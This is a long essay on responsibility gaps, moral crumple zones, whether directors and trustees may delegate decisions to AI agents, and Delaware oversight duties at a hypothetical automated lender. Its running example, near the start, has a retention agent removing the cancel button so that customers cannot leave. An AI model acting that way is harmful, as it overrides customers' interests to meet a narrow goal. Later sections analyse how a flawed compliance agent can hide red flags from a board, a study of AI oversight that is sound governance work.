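People can also be to blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular accident. The lender's directors may not have foreseen that the agent would remove the cancel button, but they could have foreseen that an agent told to improve retention might make it harder to leave. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an elevator without proper warnings. He gives less weight to statistical knowledge, because even if 97% of elevators perform close to their best, a given one may still fail. That is true, but a hospital manager who knew the figure and installed the elevator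 beside an operating theater could still be at fault when it failed.

This leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the system still caused harm. Sometimes nobody should be blamed, as in Matthias's example of a technician who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. The cases are troubling when a person who did the same thing would have been at fault. An applicant could reasonably resent a loan officer who refused him because she had not bothered to read the second page of his bank statement, but if a well-tested agent refuses him after skipping that page, he may have nobody to resent.

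### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error, though the control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filter that clogged that night.

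Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Pilots lose manual skills when automation does most of the flying, and two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had flown for significant periods only in highly automated Airbuses. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be considered to have failed.

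In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that he might seek charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking at a screen instead of the road, in which case she could bear some blame. But Elish questions whether it was reasonable to expect someone to watch a car drive itself and then take over instantly.

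When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had months to find the fault before the public heard of it. Elish chose the cases to illustrate how operators can take the blame, so they cannot show how often that happens.

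An automated firm could easily create a moral crumple zone while trying to close the responsibility gap. If the lender names an "accountable officer" who has no time to read the agents' decisions, it can dismiss her when those decisions go wrong, but she will be as badly placed as the overseer in Fink's objection to Article 14.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to specify what control a person needs for blame to be fair. It proposes two necessary conditions for such control, in an account developed for autonomous weapons but meant to apply more widely.

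The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It must also be able to adjust if either changes. In one of their examples, an image classifier tells wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photos have snow in the background. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The lender's retention agent would have a similar fault if it counted customers as successes when they stayed only because they couldn't leave.

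The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and how it might affect the world, and that people may legitimately blame her for its effects.

A person can be responsible for a harm without being present when it occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, the lender's chief executive might be responsible for a refusal in October because of what she knew when she approved the credit agent in March. Being in the loop doesn't by itself make someone responsible, because a person may be pressing a button by reflex, without the information or the options to do anything else.

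One well-informed person might therefore satisfy the tracing condition for millions of loans in very little time. But she would need to understand a great deal, and a firm cannot give her that understanding by putting her name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them meet their obligations.

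A system can meet both of their conditions and still serve bad goals. The conditions also leave open whose reasons count as relevant, so the retention agent might track the board's reasons perfectly and ignore the customers'. The tracing condition requires a human being, but some philosophers think a company can itself be responsible.

### Blaming a company or an AI system

Christian List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organized groups are moral agents and can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. If a hundred employees each make small, forgivable mistakes that together cause a disaster, the company may deserve blame that no single employee does. This would fill some responsibility gaps, and List thinks it supports holding companies liable, even under criminal law.

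List (2021) extends the comparison to AI systems, which, like companies, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. If a company can be a responsible agent, then under certain conditions an AI system might be one too. List separately discusses whether consciousness might one day give AI systems a stronger moral status, a possibility he regards as very hypothetical for now.

People blame companies all the time, which is a serious challenge to the view that only humans can bear blame. One reply is that blaming a company works through the people in it. After a scandal, employees feel ashamed, some resign, and managers change the policy. An automated lender would have the same legal form and the same kind of bank account as a conventional one, but very few people whom blame could affect.

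How much this matters depends on what blame is for. If it is meant to change future conduct, rewriting the agents' instructions, which the lender can do overnight, may work better than shaming a sales department. But a customer may want somebody to recognize that he was wronged and to regret it. Nobody knows whether an AI system could feel regret or only express it, and it isn't clear that a company, as distinct from its people, could feel it either.

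List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of acting morally, or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take on liability can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

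The objection to transfer agreements seems right for blame but not for compensation. The lender can promise to pay for its vendor's mistakes, and can keep that promise as far as its assets allow, but signing a contract cannot make it guilty of them. A director who agrees to be the responsible person for the credit agent likewise accepts that she may have to explain its decisions, and perhaps resign over them. Whether she deserves blame for a wrongful refusal depends on what she knew, or should have found out, when she let the agent make that decision.

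## Which decisions fiduciaries may delegate

We must first ask whether a director was entitled to let the credit agent decide loans, and then what she should have known when she did. Fiduciaries often delegate work. The directors of a large lender don't read every loan file, and trustees pay stockbrokers to buy shares. Courts and legislatures allow this, but they generally don't allow a fiduciary to give up the power and duty to decide that come with the office. They set different limits for directors and trustees, and they set most of those limits when every possible delegate was a person or a company.

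### Delegation and abdication in Delaware

Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a company's business is managed by its board or under the board's "direction." The word "direction" lets directors have others do nearly all of the work. The lender's board may therefore let an agent set interest rates, as long as the directors, or officers who answer to them, direct the agent.

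Section 141(c) lets a board delegate many of its formal powers to a committee of directors. In companies formed since July 1996, such a committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend a merger that the statute requires shareholders to vote on. Only directors can sit on it, and only natural persons can be directors, so AI agents could not form one.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe that the matter is within her expertise and if the company chose her with reasonable care. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025) notes that courts review these last two conditions strictly, without the deference they usually show to business decisions.

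A board abdicates when it gives up the power to direct the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder of DSC Communications claimed that its board had done this by promising the chief executive, James Donald, that he could run the company without unreasonable interference. If he concluded in good faith that the directors had interfered, he could leave with a large payment. The Delaware Supreme Court found no abdication because the directors could still overrule Donald, though doing so might be expensive. A contract is not an abdication merely because it limits what a board can do later.

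The same reasoning helps with AI vendors. Suppose the lender earns $100 million a year and would owe its vendor $2 million for replacing the credit agent early. The board could still replace the agent. If the fee were $500 million, the board would still have that power but could not afford to use it, and a court might well treat that contract differently. Even without a fee, the lender could end up in a similar position if it dismissed everyone who knew how to approve a loan and kept no other system that could do it.

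Delaware's judges and legislators have recently disagreed about how much power a board may give a shareholder by contract. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed that its board would need approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of decision. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that this violated section 141(a). The legislature responded with section 122(18), which since August 2024 has allowed companies to make such agreements with current or prospective shareholders. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late, and did not decide whether the original terms were valid.

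A vendor with no stake in the lender could not use section 122(18). A large shareholder might be able to, by getting the lender to promise not to override its credit model without her consent. The directors would still owe fiduciary duties when deciding whether to make that promise.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

In the United Kingdom, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may still take advice, and may follow an agreement the company has properly made even if it restricts their later choices. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. The minimum is what one could expect of anyone doing that director's job, and a director who knows more must meet a higher standard.

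The best-known English case on delegation, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), followed the collapse of Barings Bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost over £800 million while reporting large profits from supposedly low-risk trades. He also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, so nobody independent was checking them. The High Court disqualified three former directors. It accepted that directors may delegate and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but held that they must still supervise those people and know the business well enough to do so. Barings kept sending Leeson money although his managers did not understand why such safe trades needed so much of it. The lender's directors would be in similar trouble if the pricing agent reported extraordinary profits that none of them could explain.

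Australia's Corporations Act is more explicit about who can be a delegate. Under section 198D, directors may delegate their powers to a committee of directors, a director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, concludes in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that directors have no power to delegate to an AI system because it is not a person under the Act.

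A board can still delegate to an employee who uses AI. Section 190 then makes each director responsible for the employee's use of the delegated power, as if the directors had exercised it themselves. A director escapes this responsibility if she reasonably believed that the employee would comply with directors' duties and was reliable and competent, and if she made proper inquiries where the circumstances called for them. Bell asks whether "competent" here means good at the task, good at using AI, or both. He also asks whether delegating to someone who just passes the task to a system is, in substance, delegating to the system, in which case section 190 would offer no protection. He leaves most such questions open because he is a sitting judge and they could come before him in court.

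Directors must do some work themselves. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, an error that management and the auditors had also missed. Justice Middleton held that directors may leave bookkeeping and the preparation of accounts to others, but must read and understand the accounts they approve. An AI system might well have caught the error, but a director who approved accounts only because a system had found no errors would be relying on the system as Centro's directors relied on their auditors.

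### Trustees and their lists

Trust law is more specific. In England and Wales, section 11 of the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees authorize an agent to carry out their "delegable functions". For a private trust, such as one that a grandmother sets up for her family, everything is delegable except a short list:

- deciding whether or how to distribute the trust's assets;
- deciding whether a payment should come from income or capital;
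- appointing new trustees;
- using any separate power to delegate, or to appoint someone to hold the assets.

For charitable trusts, the Act instead lists what trustees *may* delegate, mainly carrying out decisions they have already made, investing, and certain kinds of fundraising.

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, lets a trustee delegate investment and management functions that a prudent trustee with similar skills could properly delegate. The trustee must take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing what the agent does.

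A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions. English trustees have similar protection under section 23 of their Act and are responsible for an agent only if they were careless in appointing or reviewing the agent. Australian directors, by contrast, are responsible for their delegates unless an exception applies.

Section 9 can release the trustee from liability because it also gives the beneficiaries a claim against the agent. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the work, submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. An AI system could not give the beneficiaries such a claim, because it cannot accept an appointment or be sued.

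Suppose two trustees use the same investment model, which puts half of each portfolio into one industry, and both portfolios then fall by 30%. The first trustee hired an investment adviser who ran the model, while the second subscribed to it herself. If the first trustee chose, instructed and reviewed the adviser carefully, section 9 protects her. The beneficiaries can pursue the adviser, who remains responsible for decisions made with AI, according to Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*. The second trustee made the investments herself, so no agent can be held responsible in her place. She may still not be liable, since a loss alone does not prove carelessness.

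As an exception to the English list, section 25 of the Trustee Act 1925 lets a trustee use a power of attorney to delegate all of her powers, including her discretion over distributions, to another person for up to a year. She is liable for everything that person does as if she had done it herself. This suggests that the rule on distributions has more to do with liability for bad decisions than with the decision-maker's competence.

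### Delegate, adviser or tool

A board that consults an AI system could be treating it as a delegate, an expert adviser or a tool, and the label affects what the directors can say in their defense. Suppose three lenders adopt a new fee that a model recommended, and the fee turns out to be unlawful. The first lender's directors asked the model themselves. At the other two, someone else used the model and presented its recommendation to the board: the head of pricing at the second, and an outside consultant at the third.

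If the first board claims that it *delegated* the decision, it faces the problem Bell identifies in Australia, where directors can delegate only to persons. It also could not use the defense in section 190.

The statutes on relying on advice also refer to people, which matters if the board claims that the model was its *adviser*. Delaware's section 141(e) covers reliance on officers, employees, committees and "any other person" with relevant expertise. Australia's section 189 presumes that a director acted reasonably in relying on certain advice from employees, professional advisers, experts, and other directors and officers. Bell points out that the expert must be a person. The director must also assess the advice independently, which is hard if nobody can know what data produced it or how.

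The remaining possibility is that the model is a *tool*, like a calculator. Directors have long used machines, and Langenbucher finds no special rules about them. Classifying the model as a tool fits the current statutes best. On this view, the first board did nothing improper by using the model, but it also relied on nobody. If shareholders sue, the directors will have to defend their own care in choosing the model and checking its answer. In Delaware, they might also argue that the answer was one of the company's "records", on which section 141(e) lets them rely. That argument seems weak for a recommendation, as opposed to a ledger of payments.

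The second and third boards are better off because in Delaware both could invoke section 141(e), since the head of pricing is an employee and the consultant is an outside expert. The model's recommendation was the same in all three cases. The distinction makes some sense, because directors can question a head of pricing about her reasons and the company can sue a careless consultant. But if the head of pricing forwarded the recommendation without reading it closely, her board had no more human judgment to rely on than the first board did. Bell suggests that boards should require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report, how they obtained the information, and what they did to verify it.

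Automation could therefore weaken directors' legal protection. When the lender dismisses its head of pricing and its compliance staff, the board loses the people whose reports it could most safely rely on. The compliance agent's reports may be more accurate, but relying on them is a weaker defense than relying on a head of compliance. Directors of a heavily automated lender have a selfish reason to keep a few knowledgeable employees, or to pay outsiders to examine the agents.

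The supplier of the advice may also have its own interests. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, compare relying on a vendor's AI with relying on a conflicted human adviser. In the *Del Monte* case (2011), a Delaware court criticized directors who had not properly questioned conflicted financial advisers. Montagnani and Passador think courts will increasingly demand similar diligence about AI systems. For example, if the pricing agent's vendor earned a commission on every loan, the lender's directors would need to ask whether the agent favored low rates for that reason.

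Langenbucher doubts that any one of these labels will suit every system. In the earlier essay *AI Judgment Rules*, Langenbucher (2024) argued that the rules on outside experts do not capture what is different about AI. Directors can test a human expert's advice by arguing with the expert, but a prediction system gives them only a forecast. Language models can now answer follow-up questions, though a fluent answer may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

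She proposes that courts assess each decision by how much discretion the law leaves to the board on that subject, which she calls trust, and how far the directors worked the decision out for themselves, which she calls ownership. Under her proposal, courts would be most lenient when both are high and strictest when both are low.

For example, a drug company's board might decide to fund research because AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced a promising structure. This is an ordinary business judgment, and the directors can make it without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at the structure, but they need to know how reliable such predictions are, what it would cost to check this one, and how much the company could lose.

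A lender's board may not take the same kind of risk on whether its credit model unlawfully discriminates, because the law gives it no discretion over that. On Langenbucher's scales, an opaque model that approves loans automatically would receive the strictest review. A model that uses a few known facts, and whose individual decisions can be explained, would receive a less strict review, though still a stricter one than AlphaFold would.

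### Keeping the power to overrule

In Langenbucher's view, directors can use an opaque system without abdicating, as long as they remain free to decide against it. A board that commits to following a system "no matter what" has abdicated, just as it would have if it had made the same promise to a person. This is true even if the system might decide better, because the shareholders did not elect it.

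Bell gives an example close to this line. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board. Vital had no vote, but the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to invest in anything without Vital's support. Bell finds this hard to reconcile with a board's duty to decide collectively, because the agreement in effect gave Vital a veto.

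The arrangement resembles Ken Moelis's approval rights, except that Moelis had a contract. If the firm's directors could drop their rule at the next meeting, they had kept their power and were only choosing not to use it, so the arrangement was probably not an abdication. That would not excuse directors who had stopped thinking about investments because they assumed Vital would reject the bad ones.

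The same issue arises under Australia's business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an informed decision in good faith and rationally believe that it serves the company. The director must hold that belief herself and must have consciously made a decision. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that someone who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this defense. A director who follows 200 recommendations in a row may still qualify if she considered each one, though she would want minutes that record some of her questions.

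Directors can authorize a pricing agent to make thousands of quarter-point changes to car loan rates without discussing each one, as long as they have discussed the policy it follows. They remain responsible for that policy and must keep monitoring its results.

### Whether a trustee needs a conscience

Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, would set a stricter limit for trustees, allowing AI to do only operational work for a trust, such as keeping records and calculating what each beneficiary is due. Brown argues that trust law depends on human conscience, and that only a person can weigh fairness, timing and the wishes of whoever created the trust.

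Brown regards some nuanced trustee decisions as beyond AI's current capabilities and gives *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987) as an example. A man had left 46/80ths of his shares in a hotel company to his wife and the rest to five other people. After she died, the heir to her estate asked for his part, which was about 574 of the company's 1,000 shares. The court refused because a majority holding is worth more per share than a minority one, so he would have received more than 46/80ths of the value. The trustees had to sell the shares and divide the money. This example is a weak basis for a lasting limit, since a capable language model could probably explain why the majority holding was worth more and suggest a sale.

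Trustees can follow their conscience and still reach the wrong answer. In *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees who had informally agreed to sell a property received a higher offer but felt honor-bound to keep their word to the first buyer. The court held that they had an overriding duty to get the best price for the beneficiaries, though a trustee may sometimes have good reason to prefer a lower offer. The strict rule against profiting from a trust applies whether or not the trustee has a guilty conscience. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child, and the child's trustee then took it for himself. The trustee had to hand over the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease.

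Companies can also be trustees, and Brown's cases include several banks. A bank has employees with consciences, but a company whose employees supervise an AI system could have them too. Anselmo Reyes, one of the scholars Brown answers, thinks AI itself could become an "acceptable trustee" for many trusts, because it would be cheaper and more consistent than a person and human "protectors" would assist it. Brown replies that AI has no legal personality and that such measures would not release trustees from their duties. This is convincing about current law, but a legislature could change it.

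A better argument for Brown's limit is that beneficiaries may be unable to tell whether a trustee has considered their interests. Trustees generally don't have to give reasons for how they use a discretion, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964). Suppose a trustee can pay for either a daughter's medical treatment or a son's first house, and she automatically approves a model's recommendation. The disappointed child may never learn that nobody considered his or her case. Shareholders would have a chance of discovering a similar failure by directors in the board's minutes.

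### The case for binding the board

The opposite view is that a fiduciary who insists on making the final decision may be acting in her own interest. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) starts from the premise that managers need discretion because owners cannot foresee everything. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, for example, will miss a chance to save money if the market falls. But when a machine can compute the best decision, discretion is worth less, and so the fiduciary duties that govern it matter less. The manager comes to resemble a trustee who mainly protects property.

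Keeping discretion can also be expensive. Suppose the lender's directors overrule the pricing agent 20 times in a year, and turn out to be right 6 times and wrong 14 times. If each correct decision gained $50,000 and each mistake lost as much, their interventions cost the lender a net $400,000. Because directors owe loyalty to the company, they arguably ought to restrict their own power to overrule the agent.

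Fiduciaries could keep the power to override a model and resolve not to use it, but sometimes a binding promise is necessary. For example, investors who buy a lender's loans may worry that it will make exceptions for weak applicants and sell them those loans. They might pay more if the lender promised to apply its credit model without exceptions for two years.

Company law already allows boards to delegate many decisions. Under *Grimes*, a Delaware board can promise to leave decisions to someone else if it remains able to break the promise and pay damages. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 accommodates similar agreements in the United Kingdom. Delaware's merger statute also lets the terms of a merger depend on outside facts if the agreement clearly states how those facts will affect the terms. A board could probably approve a price formula that used a model's valuation, even though it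 would not know the price when it approved the formula.

The argument is strongest for decisions that a firm makes often and can reverse. A pricing agent that handles 10,000 loans a month soon builds a record that the board can examine. A lender may consider only one merger in a decade, and it can't easily undo a bad one. Fagan accepts that machines cannot compute everything a company might face as long as some changes are unforeseeable. So a board may reasonably bind itself to a model for a limited time and purpose, but it would need a way out if the market changed unexpectedly.

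Some scholars suggest that directors may eventually have a duty to use AI. Bell quotes Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether a board, before deciding, used all the AI tools that could have added value. Florian Möslein thinks the duty to be informed may grow into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Bell thinks it is too demanding to expect boards to search everything AI could find, and would ask only whether they had enough reliable information. Even if directors had to consult an AI system, that duty would not require them to follow its advice.

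### Five decisions

The first four rows of the table assume a Delaware company, and the last assumes a private trust in England and Wales. AI systems are listed as tools because neither body of law now recognizes them as delegates. "Remains" refers to what the law currently reserves, whether or not a system could do it better.

| Decision | What the fiduciary may delegate | To whom | What remains with the fiduciary |
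|---|---|---|---|
| Loan pricing | Setting each applicant's rate under an approved policy | Officers and staff, using a pricing agent | Directing the policy, making sure that it is lawful, and keeping a usable power to change or stop the agent |
| Hiring | Screening, interviewing and choosing ordinary staff | Managers and recruiters, using AI to rank applicants | Overseeing whether hiring is lawful and, in most companies, choosing the chief executive |
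| Declaring a dividend | Calculating what the company can lawfully pay and forecasting its cash | Finance staff and accountants, using AI models; often a committee of directors for the decision itself | Deciding, as a board or authorized committee, whether to pay and how much |
| Approving a merger that needs a shareholder vote | Finding a partner, valuing the companies, negotiating and drafting | Officers, bankers, lawyers and a committee of directors, using AI for analysis | Approving the agreement as a full board and declaring it advisable, before the shareholders vote |
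| Distributing trust assets | Tracing beneficiaries, calculating fixed shares and making payments | Solicitors, accountants and banks, using AI for records and calculations | Deciding who receives what, and when, if the trust leaves a choice; another person may do this for up to a year under a power of attorney, at the trustee's own risk |

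## What care, loyalty and oversight would require of an automated firm

The law leaves the automated lender's directors mostly supervisory work. They approve a pricing policy a few times a year, and the agents apply it to thousands of applicants. If the agents break lending law, the lender may have to pay refunds and fines, and its shareholders may try to recover the money from the directors. In Delaware, shareholders would probably base the claim on the duty of oversight, which few have managed to enforce.

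### The two branches of the Caremark duty

The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it paid doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen warned that such a claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), and Vice Chancellor Lori Will's opinion in *Marchner v. Riley* (2026) explains how it works now.

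Directors can breach the duty either by "utterly" failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The second usually involves ignoring red flags, which are signs that the company is breaking the law.

Both branches require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Suppose the compliance agent sends the directors a table of 300 customers who are paying more than the legal maximum. Directors who leave the rates alone because they are profitable act in bad faith. If they instead misread the table as a list of rejected applications, they have been careless but have not breached the duty of oversight.

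Whether directors pay damages usually depends on whether they breached the duty of care or the duty of loyalty. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. A charter cannot do this for disloyalty or bad faith, and Delaware treats a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty. So if the lender has such a charter, directors who bought the credit agent based on a vendor's slides may have breached their duty of care without owing the company damages. Since 2022, a charter can protect senior officers too, but not against claims made on the company's behalf.

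Shareholders also face a procedural barrier, because an oversight claim belongs to the company and a shareholder must normally ask the board to bring it. She can skip this step only if at least half of the directors could not consider her request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. She has to show this with specific facts before she can question anyone under oath. She can ask for company records first, but since 2025 that right has mainly covered formal documents such as board minutes and papers. At the lender, she would probably see what the agents had reported to the board but not their logs.

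### What Marchand, Boeing and McDonald's added

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first branch easier to use. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business, which lawyers now call "mission critical".

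The Court of Chancery applied this to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The court allowed claims under both branches to proceed, and the case ended in one of the largest settlements of its type, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

Complying with lending law is as central to a lender as hygiene is to an ice-cream maker, so the lender's directors could not safely leave the compliance agent's findings with management and wait to hear of problems.

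In 2023 the McDonald's decision established that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. The case concerned a head of human resources who had allegedly ignored sexual harassment. A head of compliance at a conventional lender would therefore have a legal duty to pass serious warnings upward. If the lender replaces that person with an automated compliance agent, the agent has no such duty, because it is neither an officer nor a legal person. The duty then falls on whichever officer is left in charge of the agent.

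### How much the courts demand in practice

*Marchner v. Riley* concerned B. Riley Financial, an investment bank that put $216.5 million into a buyout of Franchise Group. Brian Kahn, a friend of B. Riley's founder, ran Franchise Group, and B. Riley had also lent about $201 million to his investment firm. Months after the buyout closed, Kahn was implicated in a fraud case at another business, Prophecy Asset Management. Franchise Group went bankrupt a year later, and B. Riley wrote down its investment by about $490 million.

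According to the shareholder, the directors had prepared badly. They met for just over an hour and saw financial projections from January. Three days earlier, Franchise Group had shared new projections that cut expected earnings for the year by nearly 30%, but a director who had worked on the deal did not mention them. An auditor later found weaknesses in how the company reviewed the value of its investments and in how it identified deals with insiders.

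Will dismissed the case. The board had a working audit committee, outside auditors and outside lawyers, which satisfied the first branch even if the controls were flawed. The second branch requires actual knowledge, so it was not enough that directors "should have" noticed problems. Falling projections, downgraded debt and risky collateral are business risks, which courts generally leave to directors. The alleged fraud had also happened at a separate company, and when it came to light the board had two law firms investigate B. Riley's involvement.

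The lender's directors would probably satisfy the first branch if their audit committee met every quarter and discussed the compliance agent's reports, even if nobody had measured how many errors the agent missed. Many of the credit agent's mistakes would count as business risks, so the shareholders would generally bear the loss if, for example, it treated one-off bonuses as salary and the borrowers defaulted. But if the pricing agent charges more than the legal maximum, the directors' duty of oversight applies.

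Boeing's directors won a second case in August 2026. A panel called a door plug had blown out of one of its aircraft in midair in January 2024. By then the board had a safety committee, and management reported on safety risks at every board meeting. Shareholders argued that many of these reports were red flags that the directors had ignored. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton's summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), the court disagreed and refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. It also held that a red flag must be sufficiently similar to the harm that follows. Under that rule, a report that the lender's agents make more mistakes in December would probably not count as a warning that they discriminate against women.

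Some oversight claims do survive. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes one against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, who allegedly failed to respond to clear warnings of sexual misconduct. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes another, from September 2025.

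Oversight claims very rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers did so in July 2025, perhaps the first against directors of a public company, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Blue Bell case went to trial only in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony about how they had monitored warnings "raised the court's eyebrows".

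### When an AI system controls what the board hears

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks. A court may address AI safeguards sooner in a case outside company law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

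The legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI changes how directors show good faith but not the legal test. Companies already use AI to monitor compliance, screen transactions and filter employees' complaints, so these systems influence which red flags the board sees. If the lender's compliance agent overlooks an unlawful fee, the directors receive no warning that they could consciously ignore.

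This makes the second branch circular, because the directors must respond to warnings about the agents, but one of those agents determines which warnings they get. A worse compliance agent might protect the directors better from liability, because it would pass on fewer warnings.

The danger in testing the agent comes from learning of a serious problem and doing nothing. If the directors learned that the agent misses 45% of the credit agent's errors and did not act, shareholders could later use that knowledge against them. A board that commissioned the test and then ordered repairs would have good evidence of its good faith. Directors who never tested the agent could say they did not know, but if they avoided testing because they suspected what it would show, they would be in a weaker position, since deliberate ignorance looks much more like bad faith than an accidental omission does.

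Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* reduces the circularity by treating signs that the monitoring system is failing as red flags in themselves. Its examples include a decline in the model's performance, an alert rate that stays flat for no apparent reason, and reports that conflict with outside evidence such as whistleblower complaints or a regulator's enforcement action. Directors who know of these signs and keep relying on the system may be acting in bad faith, even if they know of no particular violation.

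Suppose the credit agent makes 40 errors per 1,000 loan files and the compliance agent catches 22 of them. Both vendors then update their models, and the number caught falls to 8. The credit agent may have improved and now make only about 15 errors per 1,000 files, if the compliance agent still catches 55% of them. Or the credit agent may still make 40, with the compliance agent catching only a fifth. The board's report would show 8 errors caught in either case, but someone who reread 500 files by hand would expect to find about 7 errors in the first case and 20 in the second.

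If customer complaints had doubled in the same month, the directors would have a strong reason to order that rereading. But they would need to hear about the complaints from a source other than the compliance agent.

The cause of an error could be harder to find than the error itself. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often difficult to know why an AI model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring the model and investigating incidents.

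### The proposed duty of AI due care

Montagnani and Passador would expect much more of directors than *Marchner v. Riley* does. They propose "AI due care" as a way to reinterpret the existing duty of care when boards rely on AI, and acknowledge that no law has codified it as a separate duty. It has three dimensions:

- Technological literacy means that directors can judge, alone or with expert help, whether a system serves the company's aims and obeys the law. They need not read code, but they must know which questions matter.
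- Forward-looking risk governance means planning for problems before they occur, with risk assessments, human oversight and clear procedures for escalating problems throughout a system's life.
- Rule-of-law principles require directors to consider whether a system is fair, open to explanation and open to challenge by the people it affects. A company would need audit trails, measures of how the system treats different groups, and a way for people to seek redress.

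They illustrate the proposal with a system that learns from past performance data and gradually moves a company's staff out of rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased. A parliamentary inquiry then finds that the company has excluded whole regions, and the directors cannot explain how the system's parameters were set or why nobody checked its effects. Under Delaware law, shareholders would probably lose an oversight case against these directors unless the exclusion was illegal and the directors knew about it.

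The proposal also distinguishes three kinds of failure. In "procedural neglect", the company lacks the risk management or records that the EU's AI Act requires. In "epistemic abdication", the directors accept a vendor's assurances without asking how the system works. In "structural complicity", they knowingly tolerate a dangerous system, perhaps by deciding against an audit because it might reveal liabilities. Under Delaware law, only structural complicity comes close to bad faith. Epistemic abdication would usually breach the duty of care, but most charters excuse directors from damages for such breaches. Procedural neglect would matter if the company had no monitoring system at all or if its directors knew the company was breaking the law.

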